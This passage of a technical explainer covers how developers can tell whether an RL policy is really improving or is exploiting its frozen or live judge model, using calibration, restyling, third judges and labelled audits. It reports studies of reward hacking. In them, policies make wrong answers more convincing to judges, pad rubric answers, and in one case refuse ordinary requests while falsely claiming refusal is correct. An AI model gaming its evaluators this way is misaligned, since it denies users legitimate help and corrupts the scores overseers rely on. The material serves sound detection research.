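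During training, a program checked all 256 answers in each step against the answer key without affecting the reward. Over 100 steps, this gave 25,600 labelled answers per run, each generated by the policy at that step. Calibration measured on such answers is called on-policy. The comparison judge's mean reward stayed 0.09 to 0.13 below true accuracy, while the other judge's stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below.

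Errors in opposite directions can cancel in a mean, so Agnihotri and Kapoor also sorted the answers into ten bands by score. For each band, they took the absolute difference between the mean score and the share of correct answers. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers. This calibration error was 0.141 for the comparison judge and 0.074 for the other.

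These results show that a fixed judge can score outputs too low throughout a run, but not that this error grows as the policy changes. The comparison judge's mean error moved by at most 0.04, and a constant error would not widen a gap. Each judge also scored only the policy it was training, so the two sets of figures come from different outputs.

The mix of problems probably explains part of why the judge scores were too low. Only 36% of the answers used for calibration were correct, whereas the policy started with 72.2% accuracy on a held-out test. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy only on problems it mostly failed, the better judge's scores were too high on average instead, with a mean of 0.28 against a true accuracy of 0.17. It still underrated many correct answers, scoring only 65% of them above 0.5. A frozen judge's error can therefore change when the prompts get harder, even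 if the policy's style stays the same.

### Shifting verdicts in a virtual try-on study

*When Rubrics Fail* (Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues, 2026) describes training an image model for virtual try-on, which edits a photograph to show a person wearing a different garment. In one run, GPT-5-mini wrote a rubric for each pair of photograph and garment, then marked each item as passed or failed. The judge model stayed the same, but its failure rate varied widely.

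| Stage of training | Rubric items failed |
|---|---|
| Steps 1–5 | 11% |
| Steps 6–19 | 14% |
| Around step 40 | 3% |
| Step 60 | 15% |
| End of run | 19% |

Ikezogwo and colleagues conclude that the judge gave different verdicts to images of similar quality, but the quality had changed. A separate count of visual errors, made with GPT-5, was lowest around step 40 and then rose, so some of the later fail verdicts were probably correct.

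Comparing the start with step 60 gives better evidence for their view. On garments photographed flat, the weighted error count fell from 6.02 before this training to 5.60 at step 60, yet the failure rate rose from 11% to 15%. The rubrics also differed between garments, and each step covered only a few garments, so the rate could have depended on which ones were included. Re-marking saved images from all stages, with the same rubrics and in random order, would show how much of the swing came from the judge.

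### Where a frozen reward model was enough

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) test a method that screens each new experience before an agent learns from it. For comparison, they removed the screen and trained the agent on a frozen reward model. They used four tasks in simple grid worlds and three with simulated robots, and ran each task ten times.

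In five of the tasks, the agent matched one trained on the true reward. It failed in Absent Supervisor, where stepping on a certain cell always lowers true performance but lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present. A supervisor was always present in the reward model's training data but only half the time afterwards, so the frozen model had to score scenes without a supervisor, which were missing from its training data. In nine of ten runs, the agent did worse than the worst agent trained on the true reward.

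The agent also failed in Tomato Watering, where stepping on a bucket makes every tomato look watered. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the agent exploited the frozen model's errors until the predicted reward was far above anything achievable, while true performance collapsed.

These agents trained on the frozen model and could learn to seek out its errors. A frozen judge used only for measurement doesn't create that incentive, but it still has to score unfamiliar inputs. In a related test of the screening method, Opryshko and colleagues increased the number of supervisors on screen from one to ten. The change was purely visual, but it moved the predicted rewards far from the true ones. The networks were small and didn't process language, so the failure rates don't apply to language models. Developers can still use the same reasoning by listing the lengths, languages and layouts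 in the frozen judge's training data and checking which current outputs fall outside them.

### Truncation and parse errors

The easiest check is whether the frozen judge received the whole output, since the policy's length limit can cut an answer off before its conclusion. In the study by Agnihotri and Kapoor, training with the better judge raised average test answer length from 837 to 1,056 tokens, and the share of answers cut off at the 3,072-token limit rose from 4.3% to 9.7%. Training on the answer key had almost the same effect, so the longer answers were a by-product of real learning. A low score may be correct for an answer without a conclusion, and both judges receive the same incomplete text.

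The judge's input limit causes a different problem. If a transcript with long tool traces has 12,000 tokens and the frozen judge accepts only 8,192, it may not receive the final answer, while a live judge with a higher limit does. Developers should log how many tokens each judge received and recompute the gap on outputs that both received in full.

Parse errors that count as zeros can also distort a trend. *Rubric-Grounded RL* assigns zero reward when the judge's reply can't be parsed. Zero rewards became rarer during training, but the rewards alone don't show how much of that decline came from better answers and how much from fewer parse errors.

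### Breaking the gap down by length, format and topic

Next, developers can group the outputs and calculate the gap within each group. The invented figures below do this by writing style for the new outputs in the earlier two-by-two example.

| New outputs | Share | Frozen judge | Live judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | 60% | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| Terse notes | 40% | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
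| All | 100% | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.23 |

The gap on old outputs was 0.10, so nearly all of the increase is in the notes. But the policy may use notes mainly for difficult prompts, or the notes may contain a trick that the live judge overrates. Comparing notes and sentences on the same prompts controls for prompt difficulty. Breaking the gap down by length and topic can show whether one of those, rather than the style, explains the increase.

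### Restyling outputs with the content held fixed

Restyling responses directly tests how a frozen judge handles unfamiliar form. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of change to the inputs of fixed reward models, including paraphrases, typing errors and shortened variable names in code. Some changes make an answer slightly worse in style, which could justify a lower score, so they mainly changed both responses in a pair and checked whether the reward model still preferred the better one.

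In Wu and colleagues' mathematics pairs, the correct response always put its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always put its answer under a heading. When they swapped only these formats, a reward model's accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%. A frozen judge similarly biased toward boxed answers would underrate a policy that stopped boxing its answers.

Developers can restyle in both directions, as in this continuation of the example.

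| | Frozen judge | Live judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New notes as written | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| New notes rewritten as sentences | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Old outputs as written | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Old outputs rewritten as notes | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.33 |

Rewriting the notes reduces the gap on all new outputs from 0.23 to about 0.12 (0.6 × 0.11 + 0.4 × 0.13), so form accounts for most of the increase over the old outputs. The edits mainly change the frozen judge's score, whereas removing a trick that an update trained the live judge to reward would mainly change the live score. If the frozen judge had been outgrown, neither edit should change its score much.

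Developers must check that the edit leaves quality unchanged, as they must when removing a suspected trick. A model may supply a missing step when expanding notes into sentences, or drop a step when compressing sentences. A program can make simple changes, such as moving an answer into a box, without this risk. An unrelated edit is again a useful control, because paraphrasing alone lowered the accuracy of one of Wu and colleagues' reward models by 5.0 points on chat and 11.8 points on safety.

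Restyling shows that form affects the frozen judge's scores, but it doesn't show which score is right. The judge might underrate notes or overrate full sentences. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a judge that scored individual reasoning steps. When researchers rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of the gain in reward vanished, because the original wording had earned undeserved credit.

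### Agreement with labels on old and new outputs

Human labels can show which scores are right. Suppose the frozen judge agrees with human labels on 85% of old outputs, 84% of new outputs written in sentences, and 60% of new outputs written as notes. If agreement on the notes rises to 83% after they are rewritten as sentences, the judge was misjudging them because of their style. If agreement is about 60% on new outputs in both styles and rewriting doesn't help, the policy's outputs have probably moved beyond what the frozen judge can assess reliably.

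*How to post-train on a surrogate* also describes a second case, in which the judge overrates outputs that the original model rarely produces, so labels on that model's samples don't reveal the error. In the earlier case, where the judge underrates typical outputs, labels on the trained policy's samples don't reveal the error. Developers therefore need to label outputs from both the original model and the trained policy, including some in styles that are still rare.

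If the frozen judge still ranks the new outputs correctly but scores them too low, recalibration may be enough. Agnihotri and Kapoor had calibrated their judges on mathematics, and refitting the better judge with 100 labelled programming answers cut its calibration error on code from 0.142 to 0.090. But calibrating on one topic can increase error on another. The mathematics fit raised the comparison judge's error on instruction-following tasks from 0.199 to 0.300. Recalibration also cannot help a judge that no longer ranks outputs of one kind correctly, because the formula preserves their order whenever a is positive.

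### Comparing frozen copies from several dates

If developers have saved several copies of the judge, they can compare columns of the cross-scoring grid to find when the judge began scoring a form differently. Suppose notes first appear at step 300. If copies from steps 0 and 200 score them low, a copy from step 400 scores them as the live judge does, and all three agree on outputs in sentences, then the updates between steps 200 and 400 changed how the judge scores notes. Those updates may have taught it to understand notes or to overrate them, and labels on the notes can show which. If the copies also disagree about sentences, unfamiliar form doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

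### Replacing a frozen judge

Developers should retire a frozen judge if it can no longer tell good current outputs from bad ones and neither restyling nor recalibration helps, if it can't process a large share of the outputs, or if it is saturated on most prompts. A wide gap alone is not a reason to retire the judge, since the judge may be correctly exposing exploitation. Developers should set the thresholds for retirement before the run, so that disappointing scores don't influence the decision.

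Sometimes repairing the judge is enough. A program can convert outputs to a familiar layout before scoring, or a second checker can review only the outputs the judge rejects. When Huang and colleagues added a small language model as the second checker, their system accepted about three percentage points more of the correct answers, and more than 98% of the answers it accepted were still correct. A repaired judge counts as a new judge, however, so it needs the same overlap period as a replacement.

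Replacing the frozen judge with a copy of the current live judge is convenient but risky, because the copy would share any weakness that the policy has been exploiting. Any candidate should first pass the label checks on old and new outputs, including known failures. It also helps if the candidate is less sensitive to form. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, which reduced its loss of accuracy on altered chat inputs from 15.3 to 7.9 points but lowered its accuracy on unaltered ones by 3.1 points.

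During the overlap, both judges score the same outputs from several checkpoints, including early ones. The try-on study shows why one checkpoint is not enough. In that study, Ikezogwo and colleagues had two models apply the same rubric procedure to images from four versions of their system.

| System | GPT-5 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.811 | 0.087 |
| Trained on rubric scores | 0.850 | 0.106 |
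| Trained on overall scores | 0.867 | 0.107 |
| Trained on scores based on errors | 0.883 | 0.110 |

Both judges rank the systems in the same order, but no single conversion fits all their scores. The first improvement is 0.039 with GPT-5 as judge and 0.019 with Qwen. The second is 0.017 with GPT-5 and only 0.001 with Qwen. A conversion based on the first two rows would badly misstate the later gains.

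If the difference between the old and new judges' scores stays constant across the overlap, apart from noise, developers can subtract it and continue the old series. Otherwise, they should have the new judge re-score saved outputs back to the start of the run and plot the two series as separate lines. If re-scoring everything is impractical, a random sample from each checkpoint will do. The old judge can keep scoring a small sample of outputs in forms it handles well, in case the new judge misses a decline that the old one would catch.

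## What a third judge can settle

If the earlier tests leave the cause of a gap unclear, a natural next step is to score the same outputs with a third judge, usually a stronger model or one from another developer. But the third judge also makes errors. If T is its mean score, then L − T and F − T are again differences between errors, because true quality cancels out of both. A third judge therefore helps only if we have some reason to expect its errors to be small, or at least unrelated to those of the other two.

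### When its vote is informative

Suppose half of the outputs that the live judge accepts and the frozen judge rejects are good, and the third judge accepts 90% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones. If the third judge accepts one of the disputed outputs, the odds that the output is good rise by a factor of 0.90/0.10 = 9, which raises the probability from 50% to 90%.

This assumes that the third judge's mistakes are independent of the live judge's. But the live judge has already accepted every bad output in this group, and the same flaws may cause the third judge to accept them too. If it accepts 60% of them, the factor is only 0.90/0.60 = 1.5, and the probability rises to just 60%. The developer needs to know the third judge's false-positive rate on outputs that the live judge wrongly accepted, which can't be determined from its overall accuracy.

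A third judge that shares a weakness with the frozen judge has the opposite problem. The frozen judge has already rejected every good output in the group, so a third judge that lacks the same skill will tend to reject them too. Its rejection is then weak evidence of exploitation.

### How much judges' errors overlap

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap for nine models from seven families. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as correct. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel:

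effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

If the errors of k judges have an average pairwise correlation of φ, the judges are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. With φ = 0.391, nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. At that correlation, three judges are worth about 1.7 votes, and no number of judges is worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. A live judge and its frozen copy start as the same model, so their errors probably overlap more than those of unrelated models.

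The panel's majority vote was correct on 72.0% of items, compared with about 94% predicted for independent judges with the same individual error patterns. The best single judge scored 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. A third of the items were chosen for high disagreement among annotators, so some answers counted as errors may be defensible. But the panel was also worth only 2.0 effective votes on a separate task that involved comparing pairs of responses.

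A stronger third judge may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

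Kim and colleagues also used individual models' answers as answer keys for grading the others. Each such judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. A third judge weaker than the policy may therefore agree with the frozen judge even when the policy has really improved.

A different type of judge, such as a decision model, may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that errors were correlated between decision models and language models, even with each vendor's higher-tier model. The policy's model family matters too, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found family-linked preferences in judges from all four model families tested.

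### Self-play against a judge without an answer key

These studies measured errors on material that no one had optimised to fool a judge. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* tests what happens to shared errors when a policy trains against a judge. In the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each GSM8K mathematics training question and judged them without seeing the correct answer. The answers it accepted and rejected formed the pairs for direct preference optimisation.

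The policy had to answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, so its accuracy stayed low and it gave many wrong answers that the judge could accept. A program checked final answers against a hidden key that was not used in training. On the 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20. In a control run, rewarding answers that matched the key raised accuracy slightly without inflating the judge's scores, so the judge's reward caused the inflation.

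Other judges then scored the same policy's answers without further training. The table gives their false-positive rates before and after one round of self-play in one of the three runs. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, is the factor by which a judge's acceptance raised the odds that an answer was correct.

| Judge | False-positive rate | Odds factor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the self-judge | 0.65 → 0.91 | 1.5 → 1.1 |
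| Qwen3-8B | 0.59 → 0.83 | 1.6 → 1.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.57 → 0.77 | 1.7 → 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.57 | 1.6 → 1.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.76 → 0.92 | 1.3 → 1.1 |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 0.44 → 0.55 | 1.7 → 1.2 |

The errors transferred to larger models and to other families. The three-family panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, and 65% when averaged over the three runs. After training, an acceptance by any of these judges was almost no evidence that an answer was correct. When 20% of answers were correct, an answer that Qwen3-14B accepted had only about a 23% chance of being correct.

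The result does not hold in every setting. When the policy could reason before answering, the difference between pass rate and accuracy was only about 0.09 to 0.13. In a repeat with a Gemma model as policy and judge, only three of five runs showed the inflation.

### Which version of the judge did the scoring

These results involve several versions of the judge, and only some of them correspond to a live or a frozen judge:

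- Training reward: the paper describes one model that answers, judges and learns, which implies a live judge. It does not state whether the judging used the updated weights in each round.
- Pass rates of 0.72 and 0.94: the paper attributes these to the self-judge but does not state which checkpoint produced the second figure.
- A separate test on 128 problems: the original judge, frozen before training, scored wrong answers from before and after self-play. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89.
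- Llama, Gemma and the larger Qwen models: these were fixed outside judges.

The frozen-judge test is the most useful for interpreting a gap. The judge was the same both times and the number of wrong answers barely changed, so the wrong answers must have become more convincing. The policy had found weaknesses that the judge had before training.

### How far a judge can overrate a policy

A judge's error, as explained earlier, is the credit that it gives to wrong answers minus the credit that it withholds from correct ones. If Q is the policy's accuracy, t the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f its false-positive rate, then

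pass rate − Q = (1 − Q) × f − Q × (1 − t)

Since f is at most 1 and the second term is never negative, the difference cannot exceed 1 − Q, the policy's error rate. This limit also follows from the fact that no pass rate can exceed 1, but the decomposition shows that a policy can approach the limit without improving, by making its wrong answers more acceptable.

In the main experiment, accuracy started at 0.209, so the difference could be at most 0.791, and it reached 0.735. In one test with reasoning allowed, accuracy started at 0.836, so the difference could be at most 0.164, and it was 0.086.

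The bound can also help interpret a live–frozen gap when scores are acceptance rates. Suppose the gap is 0.20 on prompts where the policy is known to be 95% accurate. The live judge's acceptance rate can exceed the policy's accuracy by at most 0.05, so the frozen judge's rate must be at least 0.15 below that accuracy. If the policy were only 20% accurate, the live judge accepting too many answers could account for the whole gap.

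### Why unanimity does not help

Requiring several judges to agree works well if each judge rejects different bad answers, but not if they all respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of the wrong answers look convincing, and each of three judges accepts 90% of the convincing ones and 10% of the others. Each judge then has a false-positive rate of 0.50.

The three judges make their mistakes on the same answers, so all three accept a wrong answer (0.90³ + 0.10³)/2 = 36.5% of the time, compared with 0.50³ = 12.5% if their errors were independent. If training then makes every wrong answer convincing, the rate at which all three accept a wrong answer rises to 0.90³ = 72.9%, although the judges haven't changed.

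A majority vote or a weighted average has the same weakness. Under any rule where an extra acceptance can only help an answer pass, a wrong answer that convinces every judge will also pass the panel. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* proves this on the assumption that each judge's chance of accepting a wrong answer rises with one shared measure of plausibility. A judge that uses other evidence, such as the results of running a program's tests, can still catch convincing wrong answers.

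In the experiment, all three judges accepted 581 wrong answers after self-play, compared with about 497 expected if their errors had been independent at their new, higher rates. So most of the panel's failure came from how often each judge was fooled, and the extra overlap in their errors made it somewhat worse.

Training against the panel made the problem worse. When the reward required all three judges to accept, the panel's false-positive rate on 128 test problems rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not used in this training, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%, while accuracy did not change. Developers should therefore keep a third judge out of the reward, or its vote will be much less useful.

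### Making the judge answer first

The remedy in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* is to make the judge write down its own answer first and accept the policy's answer only if the two match. Just telling the judge to solve the problem itself and reject when uncertain left the false-positive rate at 0.719. Requiring a written answer first reduced it to 0.012, even though the judge could still see the policy's answer.

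A judge that commits to an answer independently can accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems. The judge here solved the problems with 93% accuracy, so its false-positive rate should have been at most 0.07. The actual rate was 0.719, which shows that the candidate's answer was influencing the judge's supposed recalculation.

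When the judge solved the problems without seeing the candidate answers, it accepted 97% of correct answers and about 1% of wrong ones. An acceptance then multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by nearly 100, compared with 1.2 for Qwen3-14B judging in the ordinary way. When the same method was used as a training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs, but the policy's accuracy did not improve.

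The model solved 93% of the problems as a judge but about 20% as the policy, with its reasoning suppressed. The judge might lack this advantage in an ordinary run, because a policy that can reason freely will make its remaining errors on problems that a similar judge also finds hard. In a programming test, judges chose the best of 16 programs, and researchers compared how often the judges passed the chosen programs with how often those programs passed unit tests. Having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced the difference from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

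The method also needs a definite answer to compare. Two good essays on the same subject may have almost no sentences in common, so a judge that writes its own essay and looks for a match would reject good work. If it looks for similar quality instead, it is again making the kind of judgement that the policy can exploit. For open-ended work, a judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests before reading the output, but the paper leaves that to future research.

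### A stronger judge can be fooled too

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* gives a reason not to treat a stronger judge's approval as proof of improvement. The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, and the training judges were smaller Qwen3 models trained to reproduce its scores. Policies trained with judges that reason before scoring came to score very well with the reference judge too. The researchers read the outputs of one of these policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and found that it had learned to deceive judges.

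The policy refused ordinary requests and added false claims that refusing was the correct response. It did this consistently in more than 100 outputs the researchers inspected. The reference judge gave such outputs high scores, and rewriting its prompt to warn against the trick did not fix the problem.

The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had no role in training. In the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares each output with a baseline model's. The policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part, above several much stronger models. The deception worked less well on the hard prompts, where the policy scored only 39.1%. However, another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared outputs in pairs, scored 90.8% and 86.2% on the two parts.

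Part of the explanation may be that the training judges had learned from the reference judge's written reasoning. The researchers also trained judges without that reasoning. For the 4-billion-parameter judge, agreement with the reference on stored examples was almost the same, 85.1 compared with 85.9 out of 100. Yet policies trained with the judges that hadn't seen the reasoning got high scores from those judges but not from the reference. Learning to reason like the reference may therefore have given a judge some of the same weaknesses, so that a policy could exploit them in both. Shared training doesn't fully explain why GPT-4.1 was fooled too.

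The third judge should be one that did not supply the labels or reasoning used to update the live judge. Even then, a two-to-one vote could be wrong. If the Llama policy's training judge had been the live judge, gpt-oss-120b would have agreed with it, and the two would have outvoted a frozen judge that gave the refusals low scores.

### Weak and strong judges with the same rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used additional judges to separate a training judge's errors from the faults of its rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions with a fixed judge, either the weak GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the policy's answers with the same rubrics.

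With the weak judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. To measure exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues took the rubric items that the training judge had started crediting since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. They calculated the share of these, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
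| GPT-4o-mini | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

New credits show what training is currently teaching the policy, whereas an average over all items also includes what the policy could already do. With a live judge, an item can become newly credited just because the judge has changed. Developers should therefore score both checkpoints with the same judge version before calculating this share.

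A separate medical benchmark, HealthBench, supports the panel's verdict. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge finished at 0.316. Physicians wrote the rubrics, but GPT-4.1 graded the answers, so the scores are not fully independent of language-model errors.

The panel may not be more accurate than the stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B. On medical answers graded by experts, the panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9 on a 100-point measure of agreement with the experts, compared with 80.2 for GPT-OSS-120B and 76.3 for the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini. Disagreement with the panel is therefore better evidence of an error by GPT-4o-mini than of one by GPT-OSS-120B. These scores are also based on answers from older GPT-4 models, not from the trained policies.

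The two training judges also made nearly the same mix of errors, though GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many credits that the panel rejected. Both often credited an item when the answer met only part of it, or implied the required point without stating it. A stronger judge may therefore make fewer errors for a policy to exploit, but not necessarily different kinds of errors.

### A check using the policy's own probabilities

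Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a diagnostic that needs no judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and calculate how probable it finds those answers with and without the rubric. For each answer, they average the log-probabilities over its tokens. The diagnostic, which they call the self-internalization gap, is then

Δ = average of [log P(answer | prompt) − log P(answer | prompt and rubric)]

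Δ is normally negative, because the policy was shown the rubric when it wrote the answers. As the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric, Δ moves towards zero. For example, if an answer's average log-probability per token is −1.2 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, the difference is −0.4. If training raises the log-probability without the rubric to −1.0 and leaves the other unchanged, the difference shrinks to −0.2.

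In all four main runs, Δ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of it. With the weak judge, Δ stopped improving partway through training, while the judge's own score kept rising almost to the end. A developer could have used Δ to decide when to stop training without consulting the panel.

The diagnostic depends on the policy writing good answers when it can see the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues confirmed that the panel's scores for those answers stayed high throughout both weak-judge runs. If a live judge's rubric changes during training, developers need to calculate Δ with one fixed version, or a change in the rubric could look like a change in the policy. Δ also can't detect a problem the rubric omits.

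### When the rubric leaves something out

Such omissions can be serious, as they were for the medical policy trained with the stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the same three panel models to compare its answers with the untrained policy's. The models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they didn't.

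The judges without the rubric rated the trained policy's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall. The answers had nearly tripled in length. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, while less than 9% concerned avoiding errors or unwanted content. A policy could therefore raise its rubric score by adding material, even when some of it was wrong or irrelevant.

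The judges without the rubric may have had their own bias. Their prompt asked them to rate conciseness and pay special attention to factual errors, so it favoured shorter answers more than the rubrics did. On HealthBench, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Still, the comparison shows that replacing the judge model is not enough if every judge has the same incomplete instructions. A third judge should score outputs with and without the rubric, and a large disagreement between the two scores should prompt a check of the rubric.

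### Reading three votes

All three judges should score old and new outputs for the same prompts, because changes in score are more informative than the scores themselves. The third judge should not know which outputs are new. The table gives an initial interpretation of each pattern of score changes and the main reason that interpretation could be wrong.

| Live | Frozen | Third | First reading | Why it could be wrong |
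|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Flat | Flat | The policy exploits an error that the updates introduced | The frozen and third judges both miss an improvement or misread a new form |
| Rises | Flat | Rises | The frozen judge misses or misreads an improvement | The outputs fool the third judge too |
| Rises | Rises | Flat | The policy exploits an error from before the freeze | The third judge can't recognise the improvement |
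| Rises | Rises | Rises | The policy has improved | All three share an error or an incomplete rubric |
| Flat | Rises | Flat | The live judge has learned to resist a trick | The live and third judges both miss an improvement |

Training favours outputs that convince a judge, so a third judge's acceptance can be weaker evidence than its rejection and should then count for less. After self-play, Qwen3-14B rejected about 23% of wrong answers and 7% of correct ones. A rejection raised the odds that an answer was wrong by a factor of about 3.4, while an acceptance raised the odds that it was correct by a factor of only 1.2. For Llama, both factors were close to 1, so neither vote provided much evidence. To estimate these factors for their own third judge, developers need some current outputs with labels.

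If those labels aren't available, a third judge that uses a different procedure is better than several that work the same way. It could commit to its own answer before grading, run tests, or check claims against sources. *JuryProbe* (2026) follows a similar principle for factual claims. When the judges are likely to share an error, it checks the claims they accepted against sources.

The third and fourth rows of the table can occur without a live–frozen gap, and *More Convincing, Not More Correct* provides a likely example. On the 128-problem subset, about 30% of the policy's answers were correct after self-play, and the frozen judge accepted 89% of the wrong ones. If the frozen judge also accepted 96% of the correct ones, about the self-judge's rate on the full test set, its pass rate was 0.70 × 0.89 + 0.30 × 0.96 = 0.91. The paper reports a self-judge pass rate of 0.91 on the same subset.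 If that figure came from the updated judge, the live–frozen gap was about zero, while both judges' pass rates were about 0.61 above the policy's accuracy.

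## Auditing with human labels and checkable answers

Several of the checks above require labels on the policy's current outputs as a final step, and more scores from models can't replace those labels. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for a policy trained against a fixed checker that accepts or rejects each answer. Suppose every accepted answer is correct in one case, and some are wrong in another. The checker returns the same verdicts in both cases, so the policy receives the same rewards and updates and writes the same answers. The training record, including the weights and gradients, is therefore identical, and a monitor that uses only this record will raise an alarm equally often in both cases.

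The same reasoning applies to a frozen judge, whose scores depend only on the outputs, and to a live judge updated only on the judges' own verdicts. Monitors can still succeed in practice if knowledge of the task rules out one of the cases, but that knowledge has to come from outside the scores. An audit provides it by comparing a sample of outputs with human labels or an answer key.

### The gap as a count of disagreements

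When both judges give pass/fail verdicts, the outputs that both pass raise both acceptance rates equally, and the outputs that both fail raise neither. The gap therefore depends only on the outputs where the judges disagree:

gap = share passed only by the live judge − share passed only by the frozen judge

The invented figures below continue the example in which the live judge gives the new outputs 0.85 and the frozen judge gives them 0.62.

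| Verdicts | Share of new outputs | Good, by human label | Good outputs as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 0.59 | 90% | 0.531 |
| Only the live judge passes | 0.26 | 30% | 0.078 |
| Only the frozen judge passes | 0.03 | 50% | 0.015 |
| Both fail | 0.12 | 10% | 0.012 |
| All | 1.00 | | 0.636 |

The gap is 0.26 − 0.03 = 0.23, which can be split into two parts using the labels. The live judge passes more good outputs than the frozen judge, which contributes 0.078 − 0.015 = 0.063, and more bad outputs, which contributes 0.182 − 0.015 = 0.167. About a quarter of this gap therefore comes from good outputs that the frozen judge wrongly rejects, and the rest comes from bad outputs that the live judge wrongly passes.

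Labels on the disagreements also show which judge is more accurate overall, because when the judges agree, they are both right or both wrong. Here the live judge is right in 32% of disagreements and the frozen judge in 68%.

Those labels don't reveal true quality, however. Suppose that only 60% of the outputs that both judges pass are good, instead of 90%. True quality falls from 0.636 to 0.459. The live judge's error rises from 0.21 to 0.39, and the frozen judge's from almost zero to 0.16. The gap and its two parts stay the same. A weakness that both judges inherited would show up among the outputs that both pass, so an audit restricted to disagreements would miss it.

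### Drawing the sample

A developer can answer both questions with one sample:

1. Score old and new outputs for the same prompts with both judges, and sort each set by the four combinations of verdicts. This gives eight groups, or strata. If the judges give graded scores, sort by the size and direction of the difference instead.
2. Choose outputs at random within each stratum, taking a larger fraction of the disagreements than of the agreements. Every stratum needs some labels, because no weighting can make up for outputs that had no chance of selection.
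3. Remove the verdicts, dates and model names, then shuffle all the outputs together. If a labeller becomes stricter during the day, this affects old and new outputs alike.
4. Avoid showing a labeller the same prompt twice, since the first answer may help them judge the second. Give some outputs to two people to measure how often they disagree.
5. Multiply the share of good outputs in each stratum by that stratum's share of all old or all new outputs, and add up the results for each set.

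The weights change the average substantially. Suppose the developer labels 300 of the new outputs: 100 that both judges pass, 100 that only the live judge passes, 40 that only the frozen judge passes and 60 that both fail. With the shares in the table, 146 of the 300 would be good, so the unweighted average is 0.49, while the weighted average is 0.64.

The standard error of the weighted estimate is

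√(sum over strata of W² × p × (1 − p) / n)

where W is a stratum's share of all new outputs, p is the share of its labelled outputs that are good, and n is its number of labels. This comes to 0.022. A simple random sample would need about 480 labels for the same precision.

Moya and colleagues use an equivalent rule to estimate a training correction from audits, dividing each audited output's contribution by its probability of selection. They warn that very small probabilities produce large weights and noisy estimates. A developer who labels only five of the outputs that both judges pass would have this problem, because those five would represent 59% of the total.

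### How many labels, and when to look

A small audit can often show which judge is right more often. Suppose a developer wants to distinguish a live judge that is right in 70% of disagreements from one that is right in 50%. The usual standard allows a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of labels is then

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 47

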